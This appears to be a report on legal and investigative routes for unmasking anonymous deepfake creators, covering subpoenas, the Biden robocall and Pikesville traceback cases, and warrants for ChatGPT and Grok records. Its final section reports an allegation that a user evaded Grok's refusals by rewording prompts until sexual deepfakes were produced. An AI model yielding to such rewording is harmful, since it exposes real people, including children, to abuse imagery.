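Whether a court unmasks a user seems to depend more on how much they copied, and why, than on who is asking. The Watch Tower Society, a publishing body of the Jehovah's Witnesses, failed to unmask a Reddit user who had posted one of its advertisements and a chart. In July 2026, however, a New York court let it identify a critic who had put a large archive of its religious texts online, along with tools for analysing their language. The court accepted that the tools used the texts in a new way, but the archive reproduced whole works when the critic could have published only the passages under discussion. Goldman points out that the Witnesses can now excommunicate the critic, a penalty unrelated to copyright. The ruling is a bad sign for whistleblowers, who often publish complete documents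 because excerpts are less convincing.

### Whether the person in a deepfake owns anything

A deepfake victim can use section 512(h) only if she has a copyright to assert. Often she has none, because under US law the copyright in a photo normally belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer, and a face cannot be copyrighted. Bayside claimed copyright in the photos in the Sheth tweets without telling the judge who had taken them or whom they showed.

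Suppose a classmate puts a girl's photo through a nudify app. If the photo is a selfie, she owns the copyright, and the fake may infringe it if enough of her picture survives, such as the pose, the lighting and the room behind her. If a friend took the photo, the friend can ask for the subpoena or authorise her to do so. But if the app kept only her face and generated everything else, too little of the original may remain for a copyright claim. Fair use would probably not protect a sexual fake, which makes no comment on the photo, though it might protect a satirical picture of a politician.

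Victims of voice cloning are worse off because US copyright law protects a particular recording but expressly allows someone to make a new one that imitates the same voice. Ruth Vale, the councillor in the earlier invented example, would have no copyright claim over the fake bribe recording unless its creator had reused part of a recording she owned.

Even the girl with the selfie might be unable to use the name as she wished. The Japanese manga publisher Shueisha obtained a section 512(h) subpoena to identify the operator of a large piracy site and wanted to be free to sue in Japan. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Subpoenas Can't Be Used for Foreign Piracy Lawsuits, Court Rules* reports that the judge limited Shueisha to American copyright claims because it had sworn to use the name only to protect rights under US copyright law. He did let the company share the information with US law enforcement.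 By the same reasoning, a victim who got a name through her selfie could sue for infringement, but suing for harassment or invasion of privacy might break her promise to the court.

### Evidence for a lawsuit in another country

Shueisha would have needed a different statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, for a case in Japan. Under it, a federal court can order someone in the United States to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. Many foreign victims need these orders because the platforms are American. The applicant must have an interest in the case, the company must be present in the court's district, and the foreign proceeding must be at least "within reasonable contemplation".

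Even if the request meets those conditions, the judge has discretion over whether to grant it and considers four factors: whether the company is a party to the foreign case, whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is evading another country's rules on evidence, and whether the request is too intrusive. Applicants usually file without notifying the other side, but the company and the user can object afterwards.

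South Korean entertainment companies and performers have used the statute repeatedly, mostly over material unrelated to AI. The group NewJeans won permission in 2024 to seek a YouTube user's details from Google for a defamation case, as 404 Media reported in *Court Allows K-Pop Group to Subpoena YouTuber's Identity from Google*. Later that year, HYBE and two other companies got a similar order against YouTube channels that had accused their groups of plagiarism and of hiding weak singing. Google had to notify the users, who had 30 days to object, according to internetcases. BigHit Music, which manages BTS, applied in April 2026 over leaks of genuine unreleased songs.

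In a September 2025 request to a California court, Bang Chan, the leader of the group Stray Kids, said that two X accounts had used AI to put his face on videos in which he seemed to make racial slurs and sexually explicit remarks. Sportskeeda's *Court documents reportedly reveal Stray Kids' Bangchan's mental and physical toll* quotes his written declaration about the harm. The judge approved the request in four days. Bang Chan's bandmate Felix won approval the same day for a request about ordinary text posts that accused him of mistreating staff, so the use of AI seems to have made little difference to the procedure.

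The British-based broadcaster Graham Norton also complained of AI-made material. He swore that since December 2025 a Facebook page called The Westminster Wire had published false stories about him, made-up racist quotations and "AI-generated images placing me in false scenarios". Instinct Magazine's *Graham Norton Wins Court Victory in Fight Against Fake Facebook Claims* (2026) adds that his 94-year-old mother, a Facebook user, saw reports of her own death. Norton's lawyers asked Meta, Facebook's owner, to identify the page's operator, but without success.

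Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Graham Norton to ask Meta for names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and sign-in logs (*In re Application of Graham Norton*, 2026). Tigar did not require a prima facie case of defamation or discuss the First Amendment, and he did not need to decide whether any image was synthetic.

The court order allowed Graham Norton to serve a subpoena that Meta could still contest, although *Graham Norton secures court order* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the order as compelling Facebook to disclose who ran the page. Meta had 14 days to object or pass the papers to the account holder, who could object until day 28. If nobody objected, Meta had to hand over the records by day 35.

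Judges sometimes refuse these requests. In late 2025, Judge William Alsup rejected a request by Royel Maddell, a guitarist in the Australian duo Royel Otis, to have Reddit identify people who had accused him of sexual misconduct. Curcio (2026) reports in *Judge Rejects Royel Otis Guitarist's Bid to Unmask Reddit Users* that Alsup called the request "overreaching". The same statute that helps a deepfake victim could expose people who report abuse, and their protection depends heavily on the judge's discretion.

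The English counterpart is the Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1970s patent case, which requires someone mixed up in another person's wrongdoing to disclose information about the wrongdoer. Indian courts make similar orders. In *CTY v Google LLC* (2026), the High Court of Justice listed what a claimant needs: a good arguable case that somebody has wronged her, a company that facilitated the wrong and holds information that would let her pursue the wrongdoer, and a proportionate request. The claimant wanted to know who had posted three YouTube comments about her, including one saying that the police were investigating her for stalking. The investigation was real, so her defamation claim looked weak, but the judge thought she might have a claim for misuse of private information. The account holder had already deleted the account, and Google apparently kept data from deleted accounts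 for only about two months, so the judge ordered Google to preserve the data until a full hearing. He saw no prospect of an order identifying people who had merely watched her videos, because watching them was not harassment.

### How often unmasking works

None of the courts, lawyers or reporters describing these cases gives an overall success rate or counts how many requests judges grant, how many account holders come forward, or how many disclosures produce a real name instead of a dead email address. Such counts would be hard to make for section 512(h) because an uncontested subpoena normally ends without a ruling. The table shows nine contested subpoenas.

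| Company holding the records | What the user had posted | Who objected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | A Watch Tower advertisement and chart | Reddit and the user | Refused |
| YouTube | A video critical of Watch Tower | The user | Refused |
| Twitter | Photos in tweets mocking a billionaire | Twitter | Refused |
| Reddit | A 27-second clip, with criticism | Reddit | Refused |
| Reddit | A 7-second clip, with criticism | Reddit | Refused |
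| X | Unreleased game artwork | X | Ordered |
| GoDaddy | Alleged clones of a gaming platform | The operator of 2 of 104 domains | Ordered |
| Cloudflare | Copied manga | The site's operator | Ordered |
| Cloudflare | An archive of Watch Tower texts | Cloudflare and the user | Ordered |

All five refusals protected critics, and only one of the four disclosures exposed a critic. This is encouraging for critics whose cases reach a judge, but we can't tell from nine disputes that attracted attention how many others lost their anonymity because nobody objected. In four of the nine, only the company fought disclosure, so a user's protection can depend on whether the platform is willing to pay lawyers.

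Users who successfully fight a subpoena can also wait years to win. Watch Tower subpoenaed YouTube in June 2018, and the user waited three and a half years for a court to quash the subpoena, according to Goldman's blog post *Court Quashes 512(h) Subpoena Submitted to YouTube* (2022). In the meantime, Watch Tower also sued the user for infringement.

Section 1782 requests appear to succeed more often, though the evidence is again a few cases that made the news. Besides those above, a Korean court obtained an order for a Facebook user's details in 2023, according to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2023). Starship Entertainment, the agency of the singer Jang Won-young, used the statute to pursue a YouTuber. Eight of these requests have a known outcome. Judges granted seven and refused Maddell's.

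A court order does not by itself identify anyone. Of the eight requests, only Starship's has a publicly reported identification. Starship identified the person behind the channel with Google's help, which The Star's *K-pop agency HYBE asks US court to help unmask X account* (2024) called a rare move.

In its *Ex Parte Application for an Order Authorizing Discovery* (2026), BigHit Music said it needed X's records so that it could then ask Korean telecom companies to identify the user. Those companies delete identifying data after 90 days. The leaks began in early March, and BigHit applied about 35 days later, on 9 April. If the court gave X the same 35 days that Meta had in Norton's case, about 20 days would remain for the judge to rule and for the Korean companies to find the earliest records.

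In August 2025, a federal appeals court held that section 512(h) does not reach companies that merely provide internet access, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* explains. If a platform has only a throwaway email address and an IP address for a user, an American copyright owner cannot use a second subpoena from a court clerk to learn whose connection it was. The owner has to file a Doe lawsuit and persuade a judge to allow a request to the internet provider for the subscriber's identity.

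The provider's answer may then point to the wrong person. Internetcases describes two 2019 rulings in suits by Strike 3 Holdings, a company that accused internet subscribers of sharing its films. In California, one subscriber produced a letter from a neighbour who said he and others used the same Wi-Fi. The court allowed the subpoena anyway, reasoning that the company was only trying to learn the subscriber's name and that the subscriber could prove his innocence later. A New Jersey court refused a batch of similar requests, partly because it found the risk of naming innocent subscribers too great.

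## Two cloned voices of 2024: the Biden robocall and the Pikesville recording

Police and regulators can usually trace someone through more companies than a private plaintiff can. In January 2024 they had two recordings of cloned voices to trace. One was a phone call in which President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. In the other, Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to be making racist and antisemitic remarks in private. Both investigations identified a person, mostly through ordinary business records.

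### Following the calls back

The robocalls went out on the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before the primary. "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the voice said, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Recipients' phones displayed the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was leading an effort to have voters write Biden's name on the ballot. The caller had spoofed the number, meaning he had deliberately chosen a false one to display.

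The most visible clue therefore pointed to an innocent person, and people began calling the number back. The first person called back at about 6:17 p.m., and ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers had arrived by about 8 p.m., according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) issued by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies. The former chair left dinner, spent that night and all of the next day correcting the message, and reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning.

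Investigators got past the false number with a traceback. A phone call often passes through several companies, and each one has a record of which company handed it the call, whatever number the caller chose to display. Starting from a particular call, an investigator can ask each company for the one before it until the trail reaches a customer. In the United States the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium under the trade association USTelecom, does this work. New Hampshire's election lawyers picked out specific calls and asked the group to trace them. The trail ran as follows:

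1. Lingo Telecom, a Texas company, was the first phone company to carry many of the calls. It identified Life Corporation as the customer that had sent them.
2. Life answered that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, had used its equipment.
3. Voice Broadcasting had made the calls for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

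On 6 February the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) publicly named Lingo and Life. News reports still did not name Kramer, but the FCC's evidence that he was the client is Life's answer to a subpoena, dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls.

Life also handed over Kramer's emails, which described the whole operation. On Friday he asked for a Sunday-night robocall to perhaps 25,000 numbers. On Saturday he sent a list of Democratic voters, the audio, and instructions to start at 6:15 p.m. On Sunday he supplied the caller ID number to display, and by 7:12 that evening Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer later told investigators that he had found the number in federal campaign filings and wanted a local one because people are more likely to answer it.

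Kramer seems to have expected the false number to protect him. The man who made the audio swore in a court declaration that Kramer had told him a spoofed call "could not be traced back." But spoofing changes only what the recipient sees, and it did not alter Life's records or the emails in which Kramer placed his order.

### The voice led to a different man

In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, Balasubramaniyan (2024) describes how his own company, Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, analyzed the voice itself. Its software removed silence and noise from a 39-second clip, cut the speech into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared their acoustic traits with output from 122 speech-synthesis systems. Four days after the calls, Pindrop reported a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using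 similar components." That qualification allowed for a related product, but ElevenLabs turned out to be the source.

ElevenLabs' own detector did much worse on the investigators' copy of the robocall than on a cleaned version. For *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) ran a recording from the attorney general's office through the detector and got a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or from ElevenLabs. The detector gave 84% on Pindrop's cleaned version, so anyone who relied on the first result would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs. A moderator on the company's support forum had said that the detector worked only on the original file, but all anyone had at first was recordings of a phone call, without the original metadata or the full range of sound.

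ElevenLabs found the account within the week and suspended it, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Murphy and colleagues. The company declined to comment. Voice cloning required a credit card, so ElevenLabs probably had a payment record, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it gave anything to the New Hampshire authorities. When the FCC later named ElevenLabs as the tool used, it relied on Pindrop's analysis and a news interview.

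Even perfect records from ElevenLabs would have led first to Paul Carpenter, the New Orleans magician who created the audio, rather than to Kramer. Kramer wrote the script, including Biden's favourite word "malarkey", and emailed it to Carpenter on the Saturday morning. Carpenter sent back two versions of the audio about an hour and a quarter later. Fortune (2024) quotes Carpenter as saying, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." He told the Associated Press that he had thought Kramer worked for Biden.

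Carpenter went public on 23 February, 16 days after the date on Life's subpoena response. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) drew on his text messages, call logs and payment records. They showed a $150 payment from an account in the name of Kramer's father, and that Kramer texted him a link to the news the morning after the calls with the word "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter also said Kramer had told him to delete their emails, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024).

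Three days later Kramer admitted responsibility, and that week he answered investigators' questions in a recorded interview. Carpenter's account was valuable because it linked the script to the finished audio and provided evidence of concealment. The public also learned from it who was behind the calls, but investigators already had the name from the phone companies' records.

### Why a jury acquitted a man who admitted it

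The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was sending false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC noted that this violation does not depend on the content of the call, so Kramer could have owed the same fine if a person had imitated the voice without AI. Lingo settled separately for $1 million.

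New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that Kramer testified to commissioning the recording, which he described as a warning about unregulated AI and his "one good deed this year". His identity was not in dispute, so the jury had to decide whether his conduct fitted the statutes. It acquitted him of all 22 counts in June 2025.

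His lawyers argued that it did not. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and had not sanctioned the January vote, so they considered it a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law didn't cover. They also said that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Biden won it on write-in votes. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, but Ramer writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

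A civil suit went against Kramer. The League of Women Voters (a voting-rights organisation) and three voters sued him and the three companies. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as conceded. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc explained that the acquittal did not block the civil claims because they rested on different statutes and had a lower standard of proof. The plaintiffs had to show only that their case was more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

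Saint-Marc recommended $7,500 for each voter, three times the basic $2,500, because Kramer had acted knowingly. She also recommended a nationwide order against further deceptive election robocalls. All three voters had realised that the call was fake and had voted. Nobody objected to the report, and the district judge, Steven McAuliffe, approved it in *Order* (2025) on 20 November 2025. The judgment carries less weight as a precedent because nobody argued Kramer's side and because Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

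### The email behind the Pikesville recording

Eiswert found it harder than Biden to show that he had never said the words. The White House called the robocall fake the next day, and the press accepted the denial. At Pikesville, many current and former students believed the recording. The voice complained of "ungrateful Black kids" and of Jewish parents. It also named people who appeared to be staff, which made the recording sound like a real conversation among colleagues.

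The clip spread on social media on 17 January 2024. According to police charging documents reported by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, three teachers had received it by email the night before. One was the athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Another told police that she had forwarded it to a student she knew would spread it quickly, and had also sent it to the media and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. It soon reached an Instagram account with more than 340,000 followers. Investigators starting from Instagram would have had to trace the clip back through the student and the teacher to reach the email.

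Eiswert told detectives early in the case that he suspected Darien, whom he had been investigating over a $1,916 payment to Darien's roommate for a coaching job that school officials said the roommate did not hold. Eiswert's investigation gave Darien a motive but did not prove that he was responsible. Darien denied any involvement and said he did not recognise the address that had sent the clip.

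Over two months, detectives sent subpoenas to Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. The records led from the email account to an internet connection registered to Darien's grandmother, according to a news report on the website of the police union FOP Lodge 4. CrimeOnline's *Maryland Educator Charged With Making Racist, AI-Generated Hoax Recording of School Principal* (2024) places that connection at her home in Los Angeles. The network address alone would have cast suspicion on her or anyone else who used her internet. But the account's recovery number, which Google uses to let a locked-out user back in, was Darien's mobile number.

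The school's network logs showed that Darien had looked for OpenAI tools several times in December and January. This is weak supporting evidence, because many teachers were curious about ChatGPT that winter, and the police described what he used as a system that produces text. Neither the police statement nor The Banner's report names the service that cloned the voice. The teacher who had forwarded the clip gave detectives further evidence, but she did not mention getting the clip from Darien until they confronted her about his role.

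The police also needed to establish that the recording was fake. Catalin Grigoras, a forensic analyst at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had later edited the recording and added background noise for realism. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had manipulated the audio and spliced several recordings together. The Baltimore County Police Department's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024) called the evidence against the recording's authenticity "conclusive". These opinions cleared Eiswert but could not identify who made the recording.

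### Ninety-nine days

Police arrested Darien on 25 April 2024, 99 days after the clip spread, as he tried to board a flight to Houston. Airport officials had stopped him over a gun and then found the warrant. He faced charges of theft, stalking, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness.

By then Eiswert had spent more than three months away from his school. He and his family received threats and needed police protection at home. So many people called the school's front desk that parents with ordinary questions had trouble getting through. Teachers who believed the recording was real feared the school might contain hidden recording devices, and one person took sensitive calls in a parked car. Billy Burke, the head of Eiswert's union, was the only official to suggest publicly that the recording was AI-generated, and he received harassing emails.

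Some of the delay came after detectives had focused on Darien. According to the Baltimore television station WMAR, they searched his home on 7 March, 50 days after the clip spread and seven weeks before the arrest. They may have needed those seven weeks for the forensic work. Still, an earlier public statement that experts doubted the recording might have spared Eiswert some of the abuse, and it would not have had to name anyone.

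In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt, and they dropped the other charges. The television station KVIA reports that prosecutors asked for six months, the most the offence allows, and that the judge gave him four, citing his apology. Because there was no trial, prosecutors never had to prove to a jury that he had made the recording as well as sent it. "I am slowly rebuilding my professional career," Eiswert said afterwards, in FOP Lodge 4's *'Life will never be the same'*.

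The search had much larger consequences for Darien than the recording did. A phone that investigators took from his home contained sexual material involving teenage boys. He pleaded guilty in federal court to sexually exploiting a child, and in November 2026 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

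### Careless suspects and late witnesses

Neither investigation seems to have used a watermark or provenance metadata. A durable watermark might have led ElevenLabs to Carpenter's account a few days sooner, but the company apparently found it within a week anyway. A watermark could have helped much more at Pikesville. If it had survived the editing and the voice-cloning company had confirmed it in January, Eiswert would have had proof that the clip was AI-generated while he was receiving threats. Detectives would still have needed the email records to find Darien.

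Carelessness helped investigators in both cases, though probably more at Pikesville. Without the recovery number, detectives would have had a relative's internet connection and a motive. If the sender had also used a VPN, they would have had only the motive, some searches for AI tools, and a teacher who named Darien after they suspected him. Prosecutors probably would not have brought charges on that evidence.

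Kramer's mistake was to hire an American calling company by email. Any customer of such a company leaves similar records, so the traceback would also have identified a more discreet client if he had given the company a real name or paid in a traceable way. If Kramer had hired a company abroad that ignored subpoenas, the traceback might have ended at the first American carrier to accept the calls. The best hope of finding him would then have been Carpenter, who did not come forward until a month after the calls. Investigators never found the makers of some other well-known political fakes, so these two solved cases are a poor guide to how often tracing works.

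## Grok and ChatGPT: identifying users from company records

AI providers can search their own records for the person behind a fake, as ElevenLabs apparently did after the Biden robocall. They often have the instructions the creator typed, which a phone company does not, and police have begun to demand them. In two of the three best-documented cases, however, investigators seem to have identified their suspect without the provider's help.

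### What a provider keeps

According to its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, collects the name, email address and phone number that a user supplies, payment information from paying customers, and both sides of each conversation. A user can easily invent the name, but a working phone number or payment card is harder to fake.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, which is also built into the social network X. Under an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service*, people who signed in with an X account could choose to bring over their date of birth, location information, posts and past Grok conversations. For these users, one company group could connect the account on the tool to the account that posts the pictures.

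AI companies keep user records for different lengths of time. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic keeps chats for five years unless the user opts out of their use for training. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, warns police that it may not keep records unless they ask. If they do, it preserves the data for 90 days and can extend that by another 90. A victim who finds a fake of herself a year after someone made it may therefore be too late to have the records preserved.

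Providers rarely need to know who a user is, but some have started to check. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's policy (2026) has allowed it to ask users of its consumer plans for proof of identity. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic can view them through Persona's system and will disclose them if valid legal process requires it. The company mentions access to "certain capabilities" and routine integrity checks as triggers, but Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) notes that the policy itself does not specify when users will be asked.

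Investigators could find the owner of a verified account much faster. But the policy does not cover business plans or the platform on which developers build their own apps, so the records for a third-party app may identify only its developer. Identity checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong, since they may have to submit a passport scan to keep using a chatbot. Fraudsters can avoid the checks by switching to a service without them.

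### What police can get, and what a victim can get

The main US law on access to these records is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and remote data storage in mind. It requires police to provide stronger justification to get more revealing records.

| Demand | What police must show | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's review | Subscriber records, such as names, IP addresses and payment details |
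| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records that reveal no content, such as detailed activity logs |
| Warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must find | Contents: for a chatbot, the prompts, uploads and outputs |

The Act's text lets police obtain some stored messages with less than a warrant. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and technology companies now generally insist on one for any content. OpenAI's policy requires one except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. OpenAI also notifies users before disclosing anything about them, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. This gives innocent users a chance to object, but it also alerts guilty users to the investigation.

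The Stored Communications Act forbids companies that serve the public to disclose the contents of users' communications except in listed situations, such as when the user consents. A civil subpoena is not on the list, so private plaintiffs cannot use one to get those contents from the company. They can still seek subscriber records, which the ban does not cover, if they satisfy the local test for unmasking an anonymous speaker. Ruth Vale, the invented councillor whose voice was cloned, could seek the account holder's identity from the voice-cloning company, but not the script the user typed. To get the script, she would have to sue the user, because a court can order a party to a lawsuit to produce his own files.

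A victim would also have to tell the company which account she meant. OpenAI (2026) warns private litigants that a name, IP address, postal address or phone number may not be enough to find an account, and gives an email address as an example of what would help. A victim who has only the picture must therefore start with the platform where it appeared and hope that the poster used the same email address for both services. OpenAI also accepts only demands that come from, or go through, a California court.

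Courts have barely begun to decide how a law about communications applies to conversations with a machine. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), the Stanford legal scholar Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and responses are clearly "contents." She points out that judges have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as a communication for more than 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. The surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell reach the same conclusion about prompts from the law's legislative history. It is less clear which of the Act's two categories of company an AI provider belongs to, or whether it belongs to both.

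If a court decided that the Act did not cover chatbots, the ruling would affect private lawsuits as well as police investigations. The Act's ban on disclosing the contents of chats to private plaintiffs would no longer apply. A deepfake victim could then subpoena the prompts, and an employer could use a subpoena to try to find out which worker had asked a chatbot how to report the company.

### How often governments ask

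Government demands to AI companies are growing fast from a very low base. The table combines three OpenAI counts with one from Anthropic. Figures in brackets are the number of requests that led the company to disclose data, where published.

| Company and period | Account records | Contents | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
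| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. Even the higher figure is tiny for a service that had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The counts do not separate requests about a known suspect from attempts to identify an unknown person, and many of the cases probably did not involve AI-made content.

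### A suspect who quoted his own prompts

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data was meant to identify an anonymous suspect. heise online's *Precedent* reports that Homeland Security Investigations agents had been looking since 2019 for someone they believed ran or moderated at least 15 dark-web forums, some of which carried child sexual abuse material. Such forums hide their users' IP addresses, so the agents could not use them to trace him. Then the suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and quoted some of his prompts and the answers.

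The agents had no account name, but they had text that OpenAI could search for. They gave a judge two distinctive prompts with ChatGPT's responses and obtained a warrant for the account that had produced them. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the case after a court in Maine unsealed the papers. The warrant covered the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. The prompts seem to have had no connection to the alleged crimes, as Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* points out, and served only to identify the account.

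OpenAI responded to the warrant with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Police arrested a man, but nothing public shows that the spreadsheet led them to him. Agents had apparently already worked out his name from personal details he gave the undercover agent. If so, the warrant only confirmed his identity, although the same method could be used to identify an unknown user.

The search was a "reverse" one because it started from a piece of text and looked for a person, whereas an ordinary warrant starts from a suspect. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes this warrant as properly limited, since two accounts are very unlikely to have received the same long answers. A search for a common prompt could return many unrelated accounts. If one user in a million had typed a particular sentence, a search of 800 million users would return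 about 800 accounts, at most one of which would be the suspect's.

Google's experience suggests how such searches could spread. After Google began complying with warrants for data on everyone who had been near a certain place at a certain time, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. It eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI requires police to identify the account "unambiguously", which appears to rule out a broad search, but Pfefferkorn doubts that anyone yet knows how strictly the company will enforce this requirement.

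Deepfake investigators have the image but rarely the prompt, so the provider would need to search stored copies or fingerprints of its outputs. If the provider kept these, a warrant based on one exact image would be about as narrow as the Maine warrant.

### Two hundred videos of one woman

In January 2026, the FBI used a more conventional warrant to request one man's conversations with Grok. He was accused of a long campaign against the husband of a woman he exercised with. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, produced with 404 Media, describes the FBI affidavit's allegations that he secretly filmed the woman, made false emergency calls that sent armed police to the couple's home, and told the husband's employer that the husband abused children.

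The FBI already knew whose account it wanted. From the records, it learned that his prompts had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim. He had also allegedly used Grok to write one of the complaints to the employer. With a similar warrant, the police in the Radnor High School case might have learned what their suspect had made.

The records have limits as evidence. The one prompt that Court Watch quotes describes a woman's hair, build and clothes but doesn't name anybody, so prosecutors who relied on it would have to argue that the description matches a particular woman. An uploaded photo of her, if the account contained one, would be much stronger evidence.

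### Reports that left out the user

Police get far more information from reports that providers send them than from their own requests. American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports on. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. No comparable federal law requires companies to report sexual fakes of adults.

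xAI sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC initially judged over 90% of them impossible to act on because they contained so little user information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote to the committee's chairman that by 10 January the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details, and that it preserves the data for 12 months. By September, xAI's reports also included dates of birth and, where relevant, image prompts, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

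Fernández also wrote that every report from 2026 contained the improved data. Allegations in a lawsuit by young women and girls whose childhood photos users had turned into abuse images contradict this. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing the suit, alleges that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photo of his stepdaughter, known in court as Jane Doe 4, at age 11. xAI's report allegedly included the innocent original photo but no generated images or IP address. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes an account that dates the report to February, after the promised fixes. The lawyers say xAI then ignored investigators' requests, delaying them for weeks. The company did not respond to NPR's request for comment (2026), and no court has tested the claims.

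In another of the plaintiffs' cases, identifying the suspect did not depend on xAI. A Tennessee girl recognised her own photos in the images, warned other girls whom she could identify and went to the police, who arrested a suspect in late December 2025, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*.

More user data in reports would not always help. Amazon's AI division filed about 1.1 million reports in 2025 with no information about a suspect, and a representative told NCMEC that its systems deliberately did not collect any. Amazon's staff later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. Many seem to have come from scans of public web pages. If each report had named somebody, police would have received more than a million false leads.

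Providers also make mistakes about their own users. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, for all kinds of violations, and reversed 42,000 of those bans after appeals. A mistaken report to NCMEC is more serious than losing access to a chatbot, because it may bring police to the user's home.

### xAI sues Terry Harwood

In the third case, company records probably did lead police to a person. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026) says NCMEC reports led investigators to Terry Harwood, 67, whom they arrested on 26 February 2026. It does not name the company that sent the reports. Harwood faces eight counts of sexually exploiting minors and is presumed innocent.

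xAI sued him in a federal court in Texas on 14 July, four and a half months after the arrest, so the suit itself unmasked nobody. The complaint does describe an attempt at anonymity. xAI alleges that Harwood opened accounts under "false identities", as reported in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), and uploaded ordinary photos of adults and children to make sexual images of them. When Grok refused, he allegedly reworded his prompts until some of them worked.

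Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that the company wants damages, a permanent ban, and an order making Harwood pay its legal costs if his alleged victims sue it. The demand for legal costs is based on a clause in the terms of service under which users agree to cover such losses. Even if the court granted that order, the company would recover only what Harwood could pay.

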